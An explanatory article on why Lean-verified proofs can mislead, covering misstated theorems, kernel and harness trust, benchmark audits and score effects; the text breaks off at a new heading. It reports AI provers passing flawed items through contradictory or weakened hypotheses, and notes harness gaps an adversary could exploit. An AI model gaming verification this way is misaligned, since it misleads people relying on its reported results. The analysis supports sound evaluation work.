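# Wrong theorem statements and faulty proof checkers: two ways a machine-checked proof can mislead

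## What a proof checker certifies and how its verdict can mislead

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them to check arguments too long for a referee, and engineers use them to show that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. More recently, AI developers have used them to grade proofs that language models write, since a checker can pass or fail a proof without anyone reading it. By August 2026, enough of these machine-written proofs were in circulation that Terence Tao announced a registry of Lean-verified mathematics in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. He wrote that working out whether a repository of Lean code proves what its owner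 claims is "somewhat non-trivial", especially for readers who do not know Lean.

A checker's verdict can mislead a reader in two ways, and either is a false verification. The checker may have accepted something that proves nothing, or it may have accepted a sound proof of a statement that differs from the intended claim. The intended claim is what people wanted to establish, and it often exists only in ordinary language.

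### From an English sentence to a tick mark

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. To prove it in Lean, somebody first has to write a formal statement, a sentence in Lean's language for the proof to be checked against:

`theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`

In words, for any natural numbers m and n, given a proof hm that m is even and a proof hn that n is even, m + n is even. The writer has settled things that the English left open. "Numbers" has become ℕ, the natural numbers from 0 upwards, and "even" has become a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, under which a is even when some r of the same type satisfies a = r + r. For natural numbers, this is the usual meaning of "even". If the writer replaces ℕ with ℝ, the real numbers, the line looks almost the same and still has a valid proof, but it is no longer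 about parity. Every real number is the sum of its two halves, so 3 (1.5 + 1.5) and π both count as even.

The user then writes the proof, normally with tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. Here the tactics extract a number a with m = a + a from hm and a number b with n = b + b from hn. They then give a + b as half of m + n and use an arithmetic procedure to prove the remaining equation.

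Lean must translate all of this before its logic can check it. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, describes the steps. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands abbreviations and translates the result into a much simpler core language, supplying everything the user left out. For instance, the plus sign in `m + n` could mean addition on any of hundreds of types, so the elaborator records in the term that it means addition of natural numbers. In the core language, the statement is a type and the proof is an object that should have that type. In the even-number example, the object is a function that takes m, n and the two evenness proofs, and returns the number a + b together with a proof of the equation.

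The kernel is the part of the proof assistant that decides whether a finished proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes the steps. The kernel confirms that the theorem's name is new and that its statement is a well-formed type with no loose variables. It then computes the type of the proof term and tests whether that type and the statement agree after unfolding definitions and carrying out computations. If they do, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the store of accepted declarations. The result doesn't depend on which tactics produced the term, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself create a theorem. It doesn't depend on the English version of the theorem either, because the kernel never receives it.

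The last step is to report the result. In an editor, two blue tick marks appear beside the theorem. In a benchmark or a training run, the result is reported by a harness, a set of scripts that submit the proof, read Lean's output and record a pass or a fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the same process into five steps, from informal problem to published score, and only the kernel check provides mathematical certainty. The paper's automated checks raised 4,833 findings in widely used Lean benchmarks and their forks.

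### The two links

A tick mark is evidence for the English sentence only if the formal statement expresses the intended claim and acceptance means that this statement has a proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, another chapter of the Lean Language Reference, tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. According to the chapter, Lean can settle the first question but cannot determine whether the statement is the intended one. The chapter lists increasingly strict checks, from looking at the tick marks to running comparator, Lean's tool for untrusted proofs. Each stricter check removes some reason for doubting the software, but even the strictest depends on the statement being the right one.

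Pollack (1997) drew this distinction before Lean existed. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, he imagines being handed some computer files and told that they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files hold a derivation in the stated formal system, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the derived formula means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem. Because that theorem is stated informally, no machine can settle the second question. Pollack allows that the gap might close in a distant future when mathematicians state their conjectures formally from the start.

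He was fairly relaxed about the second question. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof and read only the outstanding assumptions, the formal statement, and the definitions that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Readers of an ordinary paper have to do the same for its main theorem. This is persuasive for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs little beyond whole numbers, addition and powers. Other famous statements need far more definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project to formalize the theory of the Riemann zeta function and its relatives in Mathlib, which produced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, among other results.

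Pollack's remedy for long chains of definitions was a shared library that many people use and check. Mathlib now serves this purpose for a few famous results. Its maintainers have checked its statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*. If Mathlib does not state a claim, a Lean expert should confirm that the formal statement matches it, according to the same guidelines. *Did you prove it?* also warns that a proposition's name carries no mathematical weight, since anybody can define a complicated proposition, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it.

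It is easy to check a proof thoroughly and forget to check whether its formal statement is correct. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) gives the usual way to verify a large AI-written proof, which is to check that Lean accepts it, that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that it passes lean4checker, a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel. All of these test the proof. Rute lists questions that these checks leave open, and the first is whether the statement is correct and how anyone knows.

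Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, argues that the second link poses less danger in pure mathematics, where the definitions and assertions are mostly given in advance, than in the formalization of real-world problems, where the match between a formal definition and the facts is inherently imprecise. He particularly complains that computer security researchers have often modelled protocols in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted, sometimes a proof of correctness and sometimes an attack that does not exist.

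### Trusting a small program

The trusted computing base is all the software that must work correctly for a checker's acceptance to mean that the formal statement has a proof. If it had to include every tactic, search program and language model that contributed to a proof, nobody could inspect it. N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system pioneered computer proof checking, saw how to keep it small. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, describes his idea. A proof may fill several megabytes, but the program that verifies it only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a small number of rules, so it can be short enough for a mathematician or logician to read. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it allows independent checking by a small program of this kind.

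When a small program checks a proof, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, a tactic, or a language model that is wrong most of the time. A sceptic can export the proof and run a home-made checker over it. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compared an automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but chooses the topics, and a checking system to a student, who has to understand whatever is taught. He was dismissive of systems that vouch for their own correctness. Someone who doubts a story, he wrote, should not be reassured by the narrator's certainty and does better to look for support from a different person.

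Proof checkers can be small. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* documents a teaching system for arithmetic whose entire trusted checker is 234 lines of Python. To prove that every x equals itself, a student types two tactics and then the command `qed`. The tactics build a certificate, a data structure with one kind of node for each rule of the logic. The checker walks through the certificate and compares what it proves with the original goal. Building a certificate does not by itself establish the theorem.

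Line counts for trusted code can mislead because people include different things in them. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reports a trusted computing base of under 2,700 lines for a system that checks safety proofs about programs. That count covers the logic, the checker and the "safety predicate", which defines what it means for a program to be safe. The predicate is a specification, but it belongs in the count because users of the system have to trust it too. Brevity makes a checker easier to compare with the rules of its logic and a safety predicate easier to read, but a predicate may also be short because it leaves something out.

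Some proof assistants do not keep the proof. In the design that Robin Milner introduced with Edinburgh LCF in the 1970s, and that Isabelle follows, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the rules of the logic can produce a value of that type. The system performs each step and then discards it. Paulson explains that Milner chose this design because his earlier system ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs filled it up. The LCF design enforces the rules just as strictly, but it leaves no certificate to check, so a sceptic has to trust the system's kernel.

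Any checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in one of these would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. A bug in the checker itself, however, would be present on every machine that runs it. To guard against such bugs, he proposed reading the checker's code and rechecking proofs with other checkers written for the same logic. He admitted that the foundations never become fully secure, because verifying the compiler and operating system would produce another enormous formal proof, which would itself need a trusted checker. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) gives a practical reply to this regress: the last tool in the chain has to be simple. De Bruijn did not expect an absolute guarantee either, and observed only that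 computers are superior to people in every respect at mechanical checking.

### How the errors add up

The two links lead to a small piece of bookkeeping. Take a batch of accepted proofs. Let c be the share that the software accepted without a valid proof of the formal statement. The rest, a share of 1 − c, do have valid proofs; let m be the fraction of these whose statement is wrong. The share e of acceptances that are false verifications is then

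*e = c + (1 − c)m*

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.0001 and m is 0.05. Out of a million acceptances, 100 lack a valid proof. Of the remaining 999,900, 5% prove the wrong statement, or 49,995. The total is 50,095 false verifications, a rate of about 5.01%. A perfect checker would lower the rate to 5%, while halving m with the same imperfect checker would lower it to about 2.51%.

For an honest mathematician using a mature kernel, the misstatement rate m is very likely larger than the checker's error rate c, but the identity doesn't require this. For a program that submits millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes, c could be large, and the accepted proofs would then be unreliable however carefully the theorems were stated. When both rates are small, cutting either by a percentage point helps nearly the same amount, so effort should go to the rate that can be cut further.

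The quantity m is also easy to misread. It is the error rate among the statements that were proved, which can differ a good deal from the error rate in the whole collection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and a prover succeeds on 30% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, because several of the wrong ones have become trivial. It proves 285 correct statements and 30 wrong ones, so m is about 9.5%, while the error rate in the collection is 5%. If most of the wrong statements were unprovable, m would instead fall below 5%, and the prover's score would drop because it had been tested on statements that no prover could prove. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues rescored provers on corrected statements, they found that defects had raised some results and lowered others.

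A false verification can also involve a true claim. The sum of two even numbers is still even if someone states the theorem over the wrong type, but the reader lacks the evidence that the tick mark seemed to supply.

### Software between the two links

The kernel checks the term that reaches it, which may differ from the statement the reader sees on the screen. The parser, the elaborator, the code that prints formulas and the harness sit between the two, and any of them can change or lose the statement. The formal statement may then have no proof even though the kernel worked flawlessly. Such cases belong in c, which therefore covers much more than kernel bugs.

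If the software follows its documented behaviour but the writer misunderstood it, as with `Even` on the real numbers, the statement is wrong and the case counts towards m. The case counts towards c if the software departs from that behaviour, or someone subverts the software, so that it checks a term other than the statement as written.

In *Is elaboration part of trusted code?*, Nowak (2025) asked Lean's developers and users on their public chat about the risk of a mistranslation. Henrik Böving explained that nobody needs to trust the elaboration of a proof, because the kernel checks the result, but that the elaborator does have to translate definitions and the theorem's statement correctly. He still thought the risk was tiny, because a mistranslated statement would have to pass the kernel's type check and also be provable in the way the user had planned. Michael Gehlke was not convinced.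 He pointed out that many theorems that people believed have turned out to have subtle counterexamples, and that an elaborator that slightly narrowed a type could exclude exactly those cases and let a flawed argument through.

Nobody in the exchange had a measurement. Böving's argument seems right for a person working interactively, who watches the goal change line by line and would notice something odd. Much of that protection is lost when a language model writes the proof and a script reads the result. A careful reader can still print the core term and inspect the statement there, though Böving says people generally do not.

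A Lean declaration can also fail silently and never enter the environment. A script that treats the absence of an error message as success would then record a theorem that is not there. Grechuk (2025) had thought that users of AI-written Lean proofs needed to check only that the formal statement was right and that the file compiled. He learned about silent failures from other users and called the news "very unpleasant".

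The way a theorem is displayed can also mislead, because a person reads a string of characters while the checker works on an abstract tree. Pollack warned that nothing the checker reports is believable unless the reader understands how the string corresponds to the tree, however trustworthy the checker is at its own level. He added that people who discuss small kernels often overlook this. The warning is more pressing for Lean than for the plainer languages he preferred, because Lean lets users redefine notation.

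Each harness makes its own assumptions, and the better ones come with a list of them. Axiom's *verify_proof*, for example, is a tool for checking Lean proofs in bulk. According to its documentation, the tool relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly so that it can scale, and a sufficiently creative adversary could exploit this to make invalid proofs appear valid. That trade-off may be reasonable for cooperative users, but it would be a poor one for a contest with prize money.

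Peano Lab's documentation records a failure of this kind in a sister project, Lambda Lab. A 2026 audit found that four defects together let Lambda Lab's interactive proof builder report success for Peirce's law, a formula that constructive logic cannot prove. The deeper mistake was to rely on the tactic engine's report that the proof was finished. In the repaired design, which Peano Lab shares, the part of the program that owns the session keeps its own copy of the original goal, and the final check compares the certificate with that copy, whatever the tactic engine reports. Comparator does the same for Lean, using a statement that the prover could not have altered.

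## How a formal statement comes to say the wrong thing

If a statement was wrong from the start, keeping a copy of it out of the prover's reach does not help. Most of what people know about wrong statements comes from benchmarks, which pair a question in English with a statement in Lean, so anyone can compare the two. Nearly all the examples below come from five benchmarks: miniF2F (488 competition-style problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises), FormalMath (5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials).

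The effect of an error in a formal statement depends largely on whether it changes the theorem's hypotheses or its conclusion. Deleting part of the conclusion leaves less to prove. Deleting a hypothesis makes the proof harder, and if the theorem needed that hypothesis, the statement is now false and has no proof. Adding a hypothesis makes the proof easier, and adding one that contradicts the others makes it trivial. A wrong number type or definition can change both the hypotheses and the conclusion, and can make the proof easier or harder.

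### A word with period zero

An earlier version of CombiBench included contradictory hypotheses in its formal statement of problem C6 from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an error the CombiBench team has since fixed. The problem concerns an infinite word W in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. A finite, non-empty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

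Take n = 1 and the word that repeats aab forever. Its minimal period is 3, which is greater than 2. The one-letter word a is ubiquitous, because aa, ab and ba all appear, so the claim holds here.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the Lean version. It treats W as a function from the integers to a type with two elements and makes three assumptions about the period:

```
(hN  : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
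(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last line is meant to make N the smallest period by ruling out every smaller N'. But N' is a natural number and can be 0, which is a period of every function because `Function.Periodic W 0` unfolds to W(z + 0) = W(z) for all z. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2 and N is at least 3, so 0 is below N. The last line therefore implies that 0 is not a period of W, which is a contradiction. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the existence of n ubiquitous words can be proved without any reasoning about words.

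This is a vacuous statement. No word satisfies its hypotheses, not even aab repeated. The repair is to exclude zero:

```
(hW' : ∀ N' : ℕ, 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

A mathematician who reads "minimal period" assumes, without noticing, that the period must be positive. A formal statement that omits this condition still passes Lean's type check, and a kernel that accepts its short proof is working correctly.

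Zero causes the same trouble in a FormalMath item about a sequence a₁, a₂, .... The problem assumes that for every positive n, the terms a_d sum to 2ⁿ as d runs over the divisors of n. The Lean version assumes this for every natural number n, including 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1.

The contradiction can also lie outside the theorem. ProverBench files often declare facts as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and which act as hypotheses that don't appear in the theorem's own text. In *ProverBench*, a thread on Lean's public chat, Rute (2025) asked what quality control the dataset had gone through, and other users began reading the items. One item concerns a linear map T on pairs of integers with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. Alex Meiburg noticed that, because of how the file introduces T, the first axiom asserts that every linear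 map of the same type as T sends (1, 0) to 3. Eric Wieser applied the axiom to the map that sends everything to 0 and got a one-line proof of False.

### Missing hypotheses and missing questions

CombiBench also includes a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad whose first Lean version was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The problem is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so no prover could have solved it. Another error made the statement easier to satisfy. Each point was counted as the midpoint of itself and itself, which adds red points that the problem does not allow. The corrected version fixes both errors.

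A formal statement can leave out a hypothesis and still be true. A ProofNet exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook takes a linear map T on a space V and asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and on which T takes all its values. Axler assumes that V is finite-dimensional. The Lean version omits this assumption, which makes it slightly more general than the exercise, but it is still true. Given the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space will do for U. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use the exercise as their main example of a missing hypothesis and mistakenly write that the theorem fails without it.

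Their classification also groups missing hypotheses with missing parts of the question as "specification errors", which it describes as typically making a problem easier. Omitting part of the question does, but omitting an ordinary hypothesis usually makes the problem harder. The exception is a condition on something the prover must supply, where the omission makes the problem easier. One exercise in their paper concerns groups of order 312, meaning groups with 312 elements. The task is to show that, for at least one prime factor p of 312, such a group contains a Sylow p-subgroup that is normal. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose order is a power of p.) The Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime, so a prover can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup has a single element and is always normal.

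Dropped questions are common in miniF2F. IMO 1983 problem 6 takes the sides a, b and c of a triangle and asks for a proof that

*a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0*,

and then asks when equality occurs. Several widely used Lean versions contain only the inequality. A version from the company Harmonic adds that equality holds exactly when a = b = c, which restores the missing part but gives away the answer. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, a repair of the whole benchmark, leave a blank for the prover to fill with the equality condition. That is closer to the olympiad, but somebody now has to read what the prover put in the blank. A prover could define the condition as "the expression equals 0", and the second half of the proof would be immediate.

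A formal statement can also weaken a problem without omitting a whole part of it. One problem from a 2000 American competition is to find the maximum of an expression in three non-negative integers that add up to 12. The original Lean version requires only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112. The maximum is 112, reached when all three integers are 4, but a proof of the Lean version would not show that the expression can equal 112.

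### Number types, free variables and undefined operations

FormalMath problem 5164 compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains all of M and also the number 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version makes every quantity a natural number, and subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b becomes 0, and the full expression gives 5 instead of the correct values 2, 1 and 2. N is now {5, 10, 17, …} while M is still {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so N is a proper subset of M and the formal statement is false.

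A similar slip made a miniF2F item trivial. The problem's hypothesis is that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5. In one Lean version, the fourth root is written as 11 to the power 1/4, but in that position Lean treats 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Eleven to the power 0 is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. Thomas Zhu reported in Rute's thread that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, had proved the item from this contradiction.

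A free variable is a symbol that a statement uses without introducing it. One ProverBench problem is to prove that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ when all the letters are positive integers. In the Lean version, a hypothesis names the sum z, but that name is defined only inside the hypothesis. When the conclusion uses z again, a Lean feature called auto-implicit, which declares unknown symbols automatically, makes it a new variable that can be any positive integer. The formal statement therefore means that 4kxy − 1 divides no positive integer, which is false for k = x = y = 1 and z = 3. Zhu advised switching auto-implicit off for any statement that a language model writes, so that Lean reports an error instead.

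A free variable does not always make a theorem false. In another ProverBench item, the theorem is that the derivative of the exponential function at e is eᵉ. The formal statement does not define e, so Lean treats it as an arbitrary real number, and the formula holds for every real number.

Functions in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics leaves an operation undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so do the square root of a negative real number and the logarithm of 0. These conventions are consistent, but a statement that relies on the usual meaning can go wrong. The real power function caused trouble in a miniF2F problem that supposes

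*r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3*

and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. At school, a negative number has a negative cube root, so r has to be positive. Mathlib uses a more advanced definition, under which a negative r raised to the power 1/3 is half the cube root of |r|, a positive number. The equation then has negative solutions too, and for these r³ + 1/r³ is negative. Ospanov and colleagues confirmed in Lean that the statement is false by proving a counterexample.

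Division by zero can leave a statement true but make the proof more work. In Rute's thread, Deming Xu described a miniF2F item in which a nested fraction containing x equals 144/53 and the task is to show that x = 3/4. On paper, the equation excludes any x that makes a denominator zero, but in Lean the prover has to consider three such values, −3, −4 and −11/3. The left-hand side equals 8/3, 3 and 2 respectively, so none is a solution.

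Experts disagree about whether a prover should have to show that denominators are not zero. Joseph Myers, who maintains a collection of IMO statements in Lean, adds a hypothesis that the denominator is not zero whenever a hypothesis contains a division, unless this is obvious. When the conclusion contains a division, he adds the same condition to what the prover must show. Ospanov and colleagues instead deleted three such hypotheses from a 1990 problem because the contestants had not been given them, and classed the original formal statement as simplified. Myers's convention seems closer to the intended claim, since anyone who writes an equation with x² − 10x − 29 in a denominator already assumes that it is not zero.

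### When the English is not enough

The meaning of an exercise sometimes depends on conventions stated elsewhere in the textbook. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a ProofNet exercise about a vector space V. The exercise does not name a number system, but much earlier in the textbook Axler says that his scalars are either real or complex. The Lean version covers only the complex case, which is no harder to prove than the full claim. Nobody could spot the error by comparing the exercise with the Lean line alone, and the experts who curated ProofNet missed it.

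The source can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect translation of it is false. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left-hand side should be u + x√3. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u.

Even the best journals print theorems that lack a necessary assumption. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean. In seven of the papers, the team found a missing assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem is false. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2; when ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails.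 The team formalised what the mathematicians presumably meant and wrote to them when this was unclear. That was the right choice if the aim is to capture the intended claim, but it means that a correct formal statement can differ from the published one.

### What the audits counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the broadest search. Their checkers are programs that look for risky patterns in Lean statements. When a checker finds a division by b, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and it reports a finding if it can't. Other checkers search for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. The team ran them on 13 released variants of the five benchmarks, 10,318 entries in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which the team counts 398 as mechanically certified.

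Neither number gives an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of these contain the same statements in different training and test splits, so each of their 74 findings appears twice. Most findings are only warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero, which may be harmless. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. Meiburg estimated that about a third of ProverBench's 325 items use axioms, so some items must contain more than one. Zhu added that some of the axioms only carry the result of part (a) of a question into part (b). That is poor style, but such an axiom may well be true.

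Certificates also miss most errors. In the original ProofNet, the checkers certified 5 faults. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, had already found mistakes in 118 of its 371 entries. In three rounds, they read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran a prover to see whether its proofs exploited a flaw. Their corrected version is called ProofNet#.

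In *Ground False*, An, Min and colleagues (2026) combined provability checks in Lean with a language model's judgement and human review. They judged 104 of 367 ProofNet items false (28%) and another 100 unfaithful but not false (27%), for a total of 204. Some of the gap between 118 and 204 probably reflects a stricter standard. A counterexample settles whether a statement is false, but faithfulness depends on judgements that An and colleagues call subjective, such as whether complex scalars are good enough. When they applied the same procedure to six other benchmarks, the unfaithful share ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. They attribute this range mainly to how carefully each benchmark's creators had worked.

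For miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 pairs of statements by hand. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been unprovable, and wrote a proof for every item in the new version, miniF2F-v2. Some of the corrections didn't change a statement's meaning. For example, one replaced log 80 / log 2 with Mathlib's base-2 logarithm of 80, which Mathlib defines as that same quotient. The automated audit's checkers report three counterexamples in each of the two forms of miniF2F-v2, and this conflict is unresolved. A statement cannot have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the two teams examined different releases or one of them made a mistake.

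These errors can persist for years. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, point out that another team was still finding unprovable items in miniF2F in April 2025, although it had appeared in 2021. They blame the custom of publishing formal statements without proofs. Writing a proof for each statement would have exposed every false one, but not the ones that were too easy.

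Experts make fewer errors, but they still make some. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 statements by hand, then reviewed each one in depth. Language models later audited the statements and still found mistakes in 11 of them, which the team fixed before release. Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a large collection of mostly open problems in Lean, had merged 511 corrections of misformalized statements by October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements.

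Machine-written statements have improved quickly. In 2025, Lean experts working with Ospanov and colleagues accepted 90.6% of the translations that Kimina's specialized model produced for miniF2F's test problems, and 62.7% of those from another model, Herald. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports a flaw in 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, wrote for 626 problems. That figure is a minimum because the test flags a statement only when Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to a question that has only one, so it misses statements that are false for every answer.

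### What errors do to scores

An unprovable item lowers a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 such items from four datasets, corrected them by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover could solve any of the originals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Both are small models by current standards. By October 2026, newer systems had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems, and a prover that strong would probably lose far more than 3 points in 20 to unprovable items.

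If 104 of ProofNet's 367 items are false, a prover can correctly prove at most 263, or 71.7%. A higher score would suggest that the harness or the kernel had accepted something without a valid proof.

Weakened statements raise provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compared ProofNet with ProofNet# and found that repairing the weakened items lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. Ospanov and colleagues give figures for both effects in miniF2F. The table shows results on the test set before and after their corrections, using the version of miniF2F-v2 closest to the original. They call items whose goal had changed significantly "excessively simplified".

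| Test items | Goedel-Prover-SFT | Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 unprovable | 0 → 4 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
| 40 simplified | 30 → 24 | 31 → 25 | 36 → 29 |
| 45 excessively simplified | 33 → 13 | 33 → 24 | 37 → 27 |
| All 244 | 58.2% → 48.4% | 65.2% → 59.0% | 73.4% → 68.1% |

In miniF2F, more of the wrong statements were too easy than were impossible to prove, so the original benchmark inflated every prover's score. In a benchmark with a different mix, the two kinds of error could cancel out, leaving a plausible total score even though many items were wrong.

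Errors in formal statements can also hide differences between provers. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each solved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified items. On the corrected versions, Kimina's model solved 24 and Goedel's solved 13.

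## Testing a statement before trusting its proof

Researchers found many of these errors only after other teams had published scores on the benchmarks. Some errors could have been caught earlier, since a reviewer can test a formal statement before anyone proves it. The tests range from programs that run in seconds to careful reading by an expert. Each can expose certain mistakes, but none can show that a statement expresses the intended claim.

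### Automatic tests

The tests that take the least work are the checkers for risky operations that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on the benchmarks. Each risky operation needs a guard, a condition that makes it safe. For a fraction a/b, the guard is b ≠ 0, and for a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it is b ≤ a. The checker tries to prove the guard from the original statement's hypotheses, using a few automatic tactics. `assumption` looks for a hypothesis that already gives the result, `omega` does linear arithmetic on whole numbers, and `simp` simplifies by rewriting. If b is a natural number and the statement assumes 0 < b, `omega` proves the guard and the checker reports nothing. If every tactic fails, it reports a finding.

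If the checker does not report a division, it has found a proof that the denominator is not zero. A report means only that a few simple tactics found no such proof. For example, x² + x + 1 is positive for every real number x, but the usual proof completes the square, which these tactics do not do, so the checker would probably report a harmless division by it. The checker can also miss a guard against zero that is inside the definition of a structure or in a type such as the positive real numbers.

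To remove false alarms, the team had language models read the surrounding code for guards the tactics had missed. On 55 warnings the team had labelled by hand, Gemini 3.0 Flash kept 86% of the real problems, and 89% of the warnings it kept were real. DeepSeek-V3 kept every real problem, but only 68% of the warnings it kept were real. Filtering cut the number of findings in ProverBench from 427 to 277. The risk of discarding a real problem is acceptable for a large collection, but someone who has to vouch for a single theorem should read every warning.

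A counterexample search tries particular values. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple case in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, because ℕ includes 0. Isabelle has long had tools for finding such values. Quickcheck tries random values, while Nitpick translates the statement into a logic problem and uses a SAT solver to search for a small finite setting in which the statement fails. Lean's richer types make such tools harder to build. A search can also fail because the smallest counterexample is enormous, or because the statement concerns objects that a program cannot list, such as all continuous functions.

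A prover can test those cases by trying to prove the statement's negation. Most theorems have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. The negation is "for some x, H(x) holds and C(x) does not". Proving the negation shows that the formal statement is false. The FormalMath team had language-model provers attempt the negation of each candidate statement and discarded the candidate if any prover succeeded. People then reviewed the remaining statements. Some false statements passed both steps, since the automated audit later reported 55 counterexamples in the full collection of 5,560.

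A failed attempt to disprove a statement is only weak evidence that the statement is true. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's collection of research problems in Lean, reports results on a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple test facts. The company's prover AlphaProof made ten separate runs at each of two search budgets and disproved none of them. A later audit found that four of the 100 were unprovable as written, presumably because they were false.

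A search for disproofs also cannot catch a vacuous statement. If no x satisfies H, there is no counterexample, so the negation has no proof. A reviewer can rule out vacuity by finding an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the CombiBench problem about periodic words, a reviewer who tried the word that repeats aab would have found that it fails the last hypothesis. The audit's vacuity checker can only look for a contradiction, and failing to find one does not prove that the hypotheses can hold together.

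An example used to test a theorem's hypotheses should be typical. Suppose a theorem is meant for all finite groups, but an error in its hypotheses excludes every group except the one with a single element. Testing that group would show that the hypotheses are consistent but would not reveal the error.

### Testing the definitions

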